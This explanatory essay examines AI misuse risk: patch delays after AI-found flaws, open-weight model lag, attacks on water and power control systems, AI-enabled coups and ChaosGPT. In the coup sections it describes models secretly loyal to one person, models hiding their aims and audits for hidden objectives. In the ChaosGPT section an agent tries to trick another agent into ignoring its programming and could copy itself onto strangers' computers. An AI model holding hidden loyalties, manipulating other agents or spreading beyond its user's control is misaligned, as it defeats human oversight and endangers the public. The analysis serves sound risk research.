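By June, Anthropic's partners had already found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and repairing them. Software makers have to check that each flaw is real, then write and test a fix, and the owners of the machines have to install it.

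Attackers can work out a flaw from its published fix, so owners who install the fix late may end up worse off than before it was published. Restricting the model doesn't prevent this, because the fixes are public.

The restriction also keeps the model from most of the people it should help. In June Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200. The new organisations were in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Many of the partners make software that others use, so they can protect those users too, but they cannot fix problems at the users' own sites, such as a weak password at a water plant.

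### How long the head start lasts

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, and this lag limits how long a company can keep a capability from attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models of similar ability, and puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. For models released between January and September 2025, the measured lag was 6 to 10 months.

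The delay depends on the test. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but only those from almost seven months earlier on the ranges. AISI has few ranges, so it trusts the second comparison less. It also warns that these results do not show whether open models will soon match the unusually large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, came close to the strongest models on one test but not on another. Its weights were due for release less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government centres, reports that it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. But Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models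 did so in 20 on average.

A window of 4 to 7 months from 7 April closed between early August and early November 2026. The power and water companies that joined Project Glasswing in June therefore had two to five months before it closed. For Astra, released in September, the same delay ends between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects open models with comparable hacking abilities during 2027.

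These dates assume that attackers wait for an open model. Theft of a restricted model, a failure of its safeguards, or a competitor's less restricted release would give them access sooner. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Organisations repair their systems at very different speeds. The NCSC recommends fixing flaws within hours rather than days, but Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, says that attackers on American water systems used flaws in industrial controllers that people had known about for years and never fixed (CBINEWS, *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报*, 2026).

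Nobody appears to have published an average repair time for utilities, so the figures below are invented. In this example, a software maker takes three months to verify a flaw and publish a fix. After that, half of the systems that still lack the fix install it in each period shown.

| Half of the remaining systems install the fix every | Still vulnerable when an open model catches up after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
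|---|---|---|
| Month | 50% | 6% |
| Year | 94% | 79% |
| Five years | 99% | 95% |

Three extra months of delay are valuable to an organisation that repairs half its systems every month, but almost worthless to a utility that takes five years to do the same. That utility gains more from disconnecting an old controller from the internet, which it can do without waiting for a fix. The NCSC advises this for systems that their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor.

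### The offence-defence balance as both sides invest more

Attackers and defenders will eventually have similar tools, and the long-run effect depends on which side gains more from them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) argues that when both sides invest more, this often favours the attacker at first and the defender once investment passes some level. One of its examples is software flaws. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed, but if defenders search thoroughly enough, there is almost nothing left to find.

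A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds a given flaw with probability x. The attacker can use a flaw if he finds it and the defenders do not, which has probability x(1 − x). The chance that he has at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰

The middle column below gives this chance if owners install every fix. The last column gives it if each fix has only a 50% chance of reaching the attacker's chosen system.

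| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw if owners install every fix | If owners install half the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | More than 99% |
| 99% | 9.5% | More than 99% |

If defenders install every fix, better tools for finding flaws increase the risk until attackers and defenders each find half the flaws, and further improvement then reduces it. The risk keeps rising as the tools improve if only half the fixes are installed. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic later stage, in which better tools reduce the risk, may therefore arrive for web browsers, which update themselves, but never for an old pumping station.

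In the same calculation, a head start helps defenders most when attackers can find many of the flaws. If attackers find half the flaws and defenders, with better tools, find 90%, the attacker's chance falls from 94% to 40%, provided owners install every fix. When both sides find only 1% of the flaws, a similar lead would change little, because the attacker seldom finds any.

The flaws found in 2026 suggest that software was still near the early stage. According to The Decoder, Logan Graham of Anthropic says partners sometimes found twice as many serious flaws in a few weeks as they normally would in a year. That is hard to explain if people had already found most of them. The model also assumes a fixed program, but companies keep adding code, which brings new flaws. Defenders would gain a lasting advantage only once better checks before release kept up with the new code.

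### The case for and against open weights

An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so no confidential data goes to an outside company. It can also adapt the model, pay only for computing, and keep using the same version even if the provider changes or withdraws it. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the weights. Open-weight models matter to defenders too, because a small water company might never qualify for a restricted programme, and a foreign government may not want its security to depend on the goodwill of an American firm.

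The case against open release is that it is permanent and users can remove the safeguards. AISI's testers met little resistance even with the safeguards in place. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but this barely slowed the testers, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. A full-length run on a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models closest to them in performance.

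Whether a release does net harm depends largely on what attackers can already download. An open model that is no better than existing ones adds little risk, but the first open model able to do what Astra did on Zero Energy could add a great deal. It would also help defenders, though mainly those with the staff to act on what it finds. The argument for delaying release is therefore strongest for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability.

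Inglis thinks concern about the strongest models distracts from models already on the market. In the summer of 2026, University of Toronto researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 to build a program that spread by itself through a test network, finding known flaws and configuration errors as it went. Restricting Mythos Preview or Astra does not affect that program. It relies only on old weaknesses, so ordinary maintenance would stop much of what it can do.

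### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

To interrupt the water supply, an attacker must usually affect a water company's operational technology, meaning the computers that control pumps, valves and switches, rather than just steal customer records. Physical damage is more serious than locked office computers, because staff can restore files from a backup but have to repair or replace a broken machine.

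Simultaneous failures turn a local emergency into a regional one. Suppose ten utilities each have a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten use the same faulty controller and one attacker can exploit it everywhere, the chance could approach 1%. Neighbouring utilities also lend each other crews and equipment, which they cannot do when all of them need help.

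The loss then depends on how long the outage lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a power failure affects two million people and costs $50 per person per day. A 12-hour failure costs $50 million, and a ten-day failure costs $1 billion. Lost business may not count as property damage under California's definition of catastrophe. The danger to life also grows as hospitals use up their generator fuel.

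Utilities are poorly prepared to recover quickly from an attack. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, on findings by the industrial security company Dragos, says that fewer than 10% of industrial networks worldwide have monitoring. In most of the 2025 cases that began with someone suspecting a problem, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Engineers will hesitate to restart a plant if they cannot tell what an intruder changed.

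Office systems can also be slow to restore. In late November 2026 a reportedly AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and on the fifth day millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services. The government had not said who was responsible, and it is unclear from public accounts what AI contributed.

### AI and industrial control systems

Obscurity used to give industrial systems some protection. John Hultquist of Google says in CBINEWS that only a few experts understood them, and attackers usually lacked that knowledge. An AI agent can now learn how the systems work and do the job for an attacker. If he is right, AI lowers a barrier that used to keep out all but the most capable states.

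AISI has tested this with a second range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The strongest models tested up to February 2026 completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished in three of ten attempts. Like The Last Ones, this range had no defenders.

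In October, the security company Frenos published research on planning such attacks. Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan.

- Three models succeeded about 90% of the time.
- Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time.
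- The best foreign open-weight model succeeded 36.2% of the time, and the best American one 5.2%.

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low-scoring ones lacked ability or tended to refuse. An open model beat three frontier models, which is more worrying for policy than the 90% figure because no company can restrict an open model. But the study measured only plans, which nobody carried out. In the four-step example from the opening section, this counts as help with planning, which adds little if the attacker still cannot get into the control system or keep it from recovering. Frenos also sells products for this market.

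Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, argues that an AI agent's patience would help an intruder who is already inside a system to map it quietly. Industrial networks have little monitoring, which makes this more plausible than it would be in a well-monitored office network. But industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attempt might disrupt a plant and alert its operators before the attacker is ready.

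In 2026, attackers hit a series of American water and wastewater systems that supply dozens of small towns. CBINEWS reports no evidence that they used AI. Most of the targets were small community systems whose controllers could be reached from the internet and had default or weak passwords. AI can hardly raise the chance of success at such a plant, because getting in is already easy, but it could increase the number of plants that one person can attack in a night.

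The intruder who used Claude against Mexican government agencies also tried to reach the control systems of a water utility serving the Monterrey area, according to Smart Water Magazine. In July 2026, attackers using an AI agent framework broke into at least seven energy companies and stole data and passwords. Neither account describes an interruption of water or power, but the stolen passwords could help someone attempt one later.

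### Who would want the lights to go out

Most criminals would lose by causing a catastrophe. An extortionist wants a victim who can pay, and a long regional blackout would bring far more police attention than a ransom is worth. In the payoff rule, a catastrophe raises q and S but leaves B about the same. The main danger from criminals is therefore an accident, and a careless AI agent exploring a utility's network is a new way to cause one.

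States have more reason to want the ability, but they are also more wary of using it, because cutting off another country's power could bring sanctions or a military response. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If states hold back because of their goals, more capable tools alone should not produce a wave of blackouts.

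Yet some groups have prepared for attacks or attempted them. ProcessOnline's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports Dragos' finding that a group it calls Kamacite systematically mapped industrial controls across American infrastructure during 2025. Another, Electrum, tried to affect the operation of energy systems in Poland. A state might map a rival's grid for years so that it could attack in a war, when the threat of retaliation would restrain it less. AI reduces the work needed to prepare such attacks on many networks at once.

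In its annual report, the NCSC predicts repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The forecast covers attacks of any size, and most could fail or cause only brief disruption.

Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. When only a few states could attack a power grid, the skill involved was a clue to who did it. If five states could have carried out an attack and the other evidence fits them equally, each has a 20% chance of being responsible. If AI gives the same skill to 50 groups, each has a 2% chance, which is too low to justify retaliation. Investigators usually have other evidence, but an attacker who expects doubt about who was responsible will estimate a lower q. Dragos adds that by 2024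 states were arming non-state proxies, which makes it easier for a government to deny involvement.

People with a political or apocalyptic motive are harder to deter, and until now most of them have lacked the skill. One commentator in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* fears that activists with "any kind of motive" can now use AI and public documents to learn how control systems work. A group like Aum might welcome a long blackout for its own sake, but to cause one it would have to get into many systems, damage them at about the same time and stop engineers from restarting them. A successful attack on a small town's water supply would show only that the group could get into one system.

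## AI-enabled coups: when the malicious actor is already powerful

A president, a general or the head of an AI company who wants to rule without limits already has money, staff and authority, but still needs other people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this obstacle and let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state.

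The term "AI-enabled coup" covers both sudden takeovers by force and what political scientists call backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their power one at a time. It implies nothing about how many leaders would want to do this.

### The people who can refuse

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. A third official carried out the order the same evening, and a public outcry followed.

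A coup doesn't always take many people. Davidson and colleagues cite coups carried out by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Both succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too.

The argument starts from a ruler's dependence on soldiers, officials and engineers, who might refuse his orders. If AI systems can do their work, he can replace anyone who might refuse. If the systems also obey him personally, nobody between his order and its execution can object. He can bring this about without revealing a plot, because armies and companies will want to automate anyway to keep up with their rivals.

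The replacement workforce could be very large. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Nobody knows how many a human brain performs, but estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies of a system as capable as a human expert.

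### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The simplest route to a coup is through an AI system that openly obeys one person. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a plausible reason to ask that military robots follow his orders. Their makers might train them to obey both him and the law without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. In a crisis, an army might deploy the robots before anyone had settled that question.

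A company's chief executive could also order the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass this loyalty on to their successors, and eventually an army would buy equipment that one of them had designed. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. Building a secret loyalty into a leading model today would take a lot of technical work, which others at the company would probably notice.

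Someone with exclusive access to the strongest models could attempt a coup even if the army had not deployed AI everywhere. He could use the models to hack military robots already in service, or to design and build his own weapons in secret. He could also use the older method of gradually weakening democracy, with far better advice than his opponents on elections, propaganda and gaps in the constitution. Many governments have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against his critics.

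### The payoff without accomplices

In the payoff rule, an attempt is worth making if p × B exceeds c + q × S. AI helped most of the attackers in earlier cases by supplying skill or labour they lacked. A head of state can already hire skilled people, but AI reduces how many of them must take part in a crime.

In a hypothetical plot, each accomplice has a 5% chance of refusing and reporting it, and a single report makes it fail. With 50 accomplices, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With five, it is 77%. Suppose the leader gains 100 if the plot succeeds, loses 100 in punishment if it fails, and loses 1 in preparation either way. With 50 accomplices, his expected gain is 8 and his expected loss is 93. With five, the gain is 77 and the loss is 24, so the attempt becomes worth making. His B may also grow, because he has fewer supporters to reward afterwards.

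In practice, people's decisions to refuse are correlated. Plotters choose people they trust, and soldiers are more likely to join a coup if they believe it will succeed. The correlation is stronger with AI, because thousands of copies of one model will tend to obey or refuse together, so they effectively count as one accomplice. A leader who finds a way to make one copy obey may get the whole force, but he would get none of it if the model reliably refused.

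Far fewer people are in a position to attempt an AI-enabled coup than to attempt fraud or hacking. The number of actors in the formula for society's risk is therefore tiny, and the danger comes from the damage each successful coup would do.

### Why a lasting dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe

A bloodless coup would not count as a catastrophe under California's definition, which is based on deaths, serious injuries and property damage. Researchers who study the long-term future use a different definition. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines an existential catastrophe as one in which humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential. This includes extinction and a permanent worldwide dictatorship, even if everyone survives under it.

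Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, his allies turned on him, his people rebelled or a foreign army defeated him. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could weaken each of these checks. A dictator could build AI systems that kept pursuing his goals after his death. He could also replace his allies with loyal AI systems, and strikes would achieve little once machines did the work. If his country led in AI and came to dominate the rest, no foreign army could remove him.

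A regime's chance of lasting for centuries depends heavily on its yearly chance of collapse. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 0.004% chance of lasting 500 years (0.98⁵⁰⁰). If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime would have a 95% chance of lasting that long. These rates are invented, and nobody has evidence about how stable such a regime would be. Rivals could also prevent the regime from becoming permanent if they kept control of their own countries.

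### War, dictatorship and decay

Martin considers several ways in which human decisions about transformative AI, which would be far more powerful than today's AI, could lead to existential catastrophe. He uses "misuse" to cover reckless decisions as well as malicious ones.

| Route | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Rival powers fight with new weapons that AI helped design | Moderate | High |
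| Lasting totalitarianism | A group uses a lead in AI to impose its values on the rest of humanity | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay | Cheap weapons, fragile infrastructure and misinformation slowly weaken society | High | Low to moderate |

He worries most about war, because new technologies have often proved destructive through war and the path to mass death is clear. A race for advanced AI could make a conflict look all-or-nothing, which would give the side falling behind a reason to strike early. Among new weapons, he considers AI-enhanced cyberattacks and biological weapons the most dangerous in the near term, since they depend more on software than on hardware. But Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a summary of his findings, notes that automated military command might lower the risk in some scenarios by making decisions more precise and considered.

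Martin says his scores are based on intuition, not rigorous analysis. He also drew on a 2019 survey in which AI researchers estimated the likelihood of different scenarios, and their median confidence in their answers was only 2 out of 7.

He rates lasting totalitarianism as less plausible than war partly because totalitarian states are rare. Davidson and colleagues give a reason to discount that rarity. If such states are rare because rulers need so many willing helpers, their rarity is weak evidence about a world in which rulers don't need those helpers. The two reports also cover different events, and a coup in one country would be much easier to achieve than permanent control over humanity.

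The routes can reinforce one another. Fear of war is one of the main reasons an army might rush to deploy robots with a flawed chain of command.

### Surveillance cases

Some of the abilities a coup would use already exist in weaker forms. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described surveillance, propaganda and weapons work as well as the hacking and biology cases. It cautioned that it had chosen the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

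The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* counts nine cases of alleged mass surveillance. In one case, two linked Iranian units with 16 Claude accounts claimed to have watched or profiled 6,388 Iranians over a year. They analysed 155,216 tweets to identify 39 opposition accounts. A person would need weeks to read all those tweets.

Another operation, based in China, monitored Catholic leaders, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Christians in Taiwan. Okezone's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026), an Indonesian article relaying an account from the magazine *Bitter Winter*, reports that the operators used Claude in place of a team of analysts to write personnel files, investigative leads and daily briefings. One user identified himself as an information security officer for the Chinese state. When reporters asked about the wider report, China's foreign ministry said it was not aware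 of the report and opposed smears against China, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

These cases support one step in the coup argument, which is that a chatbot can replace an analyst who might leak what he reads or quietly leave a name off a list. But Iran and China watched dissidents long before chatbots, and the cases don't show how much more they learned with Claude's help. A government also still needs police to arrest the people it identifies. And because the operators relied on a foreign company's model, the company could detect them and cut them off, which it could not do to a state that ran its own model.

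### Propaganda without an audience

The propaganda case is the clearest example of a large operation with a small effect. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran influence campaigns for hire. Shivam's *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* describes about 70 fake local news sites, matching accounts on X and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Claude rewrote the same story for readers with different political views, and the operators added the names of invented journalists.

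Most of the articles attracted little interest from real readers, and Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread significantly beyond the network's own sites and accounts. AI had made writing nearly free, but the agency still lacked readers. A head of state has less trouble finding an audience, because he already commands attention and may control a broadcaster. Cheap writing would therefore be worth more to him than it was to LKM, though he can also afford to hire writers.

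### AI against expert persuaders

Conversation may change minds more effectively than unread articles. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June and since revised, compared AI with skilled people in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about something other than politics.

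| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After the AI beat them, 43 returned for coaching, where they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost.

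The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

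In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

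This is good evidence that AI can out-argue experts in text, but it is far from showing that AI persuasion could bring about a seizure of power. The participants were paid and had agreed to talk, and shifting opinion on a policy question by 13 points is much easier than persuading an officer to arrest legislators. Repetition might sustain the effect, but a campaign would first have to get voters to spend 14 minutes with a chatbot.

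The study's most direct relevance to coups concerns labour. Fourteen-minute conversations with a million voters would take about 233,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 130 people, any of whom could object to a dishonest message or report it. With AI, a handful of staff could run the campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if every campaign had equally good AI, the companies that supply it could still gain power, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could benefit small charities and activists by helping them compete with richer rivals.

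### Weapons that need fewer people

In two of Anthropic's weapons cases, AI came closer to replacing soldiers and engineers. The Straits Times reports that operators in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. According to The Tribune, the system could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude Code in place of guidance engineers while developing a rocket and a long-range missile.

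The Yemeni group's test of the guided rocket appears to have failed, and The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying it has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. A drone swarm also needs people to build, charge, transport and launch it. Software that chooses a target removes one person who might refuse to fire, but controlling a capital city takes much more, including posting guards, making arrests and keeping the government running afterwards.

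### Objections to the scenario

Davidson and colleagues, writing in April 2025, acknowledge that all three of their risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than what existed then, and that the two involving loyalty also require governments or armies to deploy it. They argue that work has to start before the danger arrives because good rules take years to agree on. This is a sound reason to prepare, though it doesn't show that the danger will arrive soon.

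Davidson and colleagues expect the leading AI developers to pull further ahead of rival companies and states. They agree that a small group would struggle to take over if everyone had the same capabilities, but training costs are rising, governments may merge projects, and AI that improves AI could turn a short lead into a long one. They cite Davidson's own estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI research is fully automated, software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months. A four-month lead, which would matter little if progress were steady, would then equal about three years of progress at today's pace.

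They also list reasons why the number of leading developers might grow. More than twenty groups have trained very costly models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, and followers can often copy an advance cheaply or steal it. Whether the number shrinks or grows is perhaps the most important open question in their argument. Foreign rivals are a weaker check than domestic ones, because another country's AI may deter an invasion but does little to stop a president from dissolving his own legislature.

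Institutions can also adapt. Armies test what they buy, courts can block a deployment, and the public will press for government systems to follow the law. Davidson and colleagues expect such scrutiny but fear that it will weaken in an emergency, and they note that competition lawsuits and new laws often take years. Their case is strongest if AI advances within months. If adoption takes decades, as it has with many technologies, legislators will have time to learn from smaller abuses.

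Using physical force still requires people, and robots that could replace infantry do not yet exist in large numbers. But a plotter needs to control only part of the forces if the others stand aside. Partial automation would also help by reducing the number of accomplices he needs. In the hypothetical plot above, cutting accomplices from 50 to 20 raises the chance that nobody talks from 8% to 36%.

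A plotter also has to trust the AI. One commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that a person who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because he can't easily use other people to control them. Fear of this might deter a careful leader. If it doesn't, and the AI takes power instead of him, the public is no better off.

### Proposed protections

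Most of the protections Davidson and colleagues propose would restore people, or something like them, who can refuse to take part in a coup. Developers would train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI systems. Military orders would need approval from several officials, so no one person could direct enough machines to stage a coup. Companies would record how their own staff use the strongest models, and security rules would apply to senior executives too.

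Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An audit is therefore much more useful if the company has to give the auditors its training data.

Armies would also buy from several suppliers. If each of three suppliers had an independent 20% chance of delivering systems with a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three did so would be 0.8%. This protection fails if all three use the same company's AI to design their products, because one corrupted model could then compromise every supplier.

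The obvious weakness of these rules is that they often restrain the same people who would enforce them. Davidson and colleagues answer that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that others could resist the removal of rules already in place. For instance, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. This argument is persuasive for opportunists, but a determined leader with a loyal party could remove many of the protections before he needed to break any.

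### Restricted access and concentrated power

Measures against small attackers can increase the risk of a coup. Restricting the strongest hacking models to vetted users keeps them from criminals, but it also leaves their abilities with a few companies and whoever can give those companies orders. Martin finds the same conflict in surveillance, where monitoring that a state needs against terrorists with dangerous AI could expand into permanent control.

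*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, opposes limiting advanced AI to "the blessed few" and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* argues for open-weight models, which help prevent the concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse.

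The best balance between sharing and restricting AI depends on the capability. Wide access to help with designing a virus would do almost nothing to restrain a dictator, and it could let a small group kill millions. Wide access to legal analysis and political strategy helps an opposition keep up with a government and helps a terrorist much less. Davidson and colleagues therefore want general intellectual and strategic abilities shared with the public if possible. They would keep weapons development under close government oversight, and would use powerful hacking tools to strengthen critical systems before releasing the tools widely.

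Much of the benefit of sharing a dangerous hacking model may come from the first few additional holders. In an invented example, each holder has a 0.1% chance a year of letting a criminal use the model and a 10% chance of going along with a leader's abuse of power. The leader succeeds only if every holder goes along.

| Independent holders | Chance that a criminal gets access | Chance that every holder goes along |
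|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | Effectively zero |

Having three holders instead of one gives much better protection against a leader and only slightly more exposure to criminals. This assumes the holders are independent, which is doubtful when they are companies in the same country. If one government can compel all three to cooperate, the chance that they all go along could be close to the 10% for a single holder. Davidson and colleagues therefore want legislators, auditors and several branches of government to have access too, not only more companies.

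## Agents given a destructive goal

In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out a series of steps, told an agent named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. Unlike a would-be dictator who directs his AI systems, the user left almost every decision about what to do next to the agent, which was set to keep running until it had finished.

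Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that an agent given this goal searched Google for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then tried to enlist a second agent. When the second agent replied that it was focused on peace, the first tried to trick it into ignoring its programming and failed. The only result was two tweets to 19 followers. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* adds that the agent planned to gain power by manipulating people, but only within the law.

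Hendrycks and colleagues describe ChaosGPT as GPT-4 with its safety filters bypassed, while The Decoder says it ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Either model would have failed because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the agent could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, treats the episode as a joke "for now" (Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*). The user posted a video of the run and may well have been more interested in getting an audience than in causing a catastrophe. We can learn little from people who expect such an order to fail about how many would give it if they expected it to succeed. But someone did give the order within about a month of GPT-4's release, and once an agent can carry it out, the harm would be much the same even if the person was joking.

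### Delegating the whole goal

The attackers in the shootings and bombings asked chatbots for help with their own plans, and the criminals who used hacking agents still chose at least some targets and dealt with what they stole. Someone who delegates the whole goal to an agent needs no plan and little skill. In the payoff rule, the cost c falls to what it takes to start the agent.

A person who gives an agent a destructive goal doesn't need to stay motivated. Suppose, for illustration, that someone working on a year-long plot has a 5% chance each week of losing his nerve or interest. The chance that he is still working on it after a year is 0.95⁵², or about 7%. An agent he started in the first week would keep working after he quit, even if he had started it on impulse.

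A person who gives an agent a destructive goal and then changes his mind may be unable to stop it. Unplugging his own computer won't stop any copies the agent has made of itself on strangers' computers.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that the risks peculiar to agents come from taking humans out of the loop, and that enforcers will need ways to identify the users behind harmful agents. If an agent acts weeks after its user last touched it, investigators have to trace its actions further back to reach the user, which may lower q, the chance of capture.

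### Why someone might release a harmful agent on purpose

In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argues that the fastest route to a dangerous autonomous AI is for a person with the skill and means to build one with the explicit goal of destroying humanity or part of it. The motives he lists are anger, often over injustice; hatred that comes from racism, conspiracy theories or religious cults; sociopathy; and psychological instability or psychosis. Such people are already violent, but they are fairly rare and usually lack the means to harm everyone, which a public recipe for a dangerous AI would give them.

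Hendrycks and colleagues also list people who might not want to hurt anyone. Some are accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it. Some think AI should succeed humanity; the computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, has argued that "succession to AI is inevitable". Others may grow attached to a chatbot companion and demand its freedom. Hendrycks and colleagues also include workers who lose their livelihoods to automation and want revenge, and sociopaths and psychopaths, whom they put at around 3% of the population.

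That last figure is a poor measure of the danger, because three per cent of eight billion people is 240 million, and almost none of them try to kill strangers on a mass scale. The quotations about succession are predictions or moral views, and none describes a plan to release a harmful system. Bostrom's guess of one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, is no better measured, but it at least refers to people who would act.

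In his FAQ, Bengio turns the argument into a formula and invites readers to supply their own numbers:

risk = A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D)

A is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build an AI that outperforms humans at a very wide range of tasks. B is the chance that someone would then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal, and C is the chance that someone's instructions would make it dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences would protect us.

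If B is close to 1, the middle factor is also close to 1 regardless of C, and the risk is roughly A × (1 − D). If A is 50% and D is 90%, for example, the risk is about 5%. Preventing accidental misalignment would barely change that figure, except by giving defenders AI systems they could trust. Bengio thinks such systems would help but doesn't want to rely on them alone, because the first AI to make a large jump in ability might be more capable than any other.

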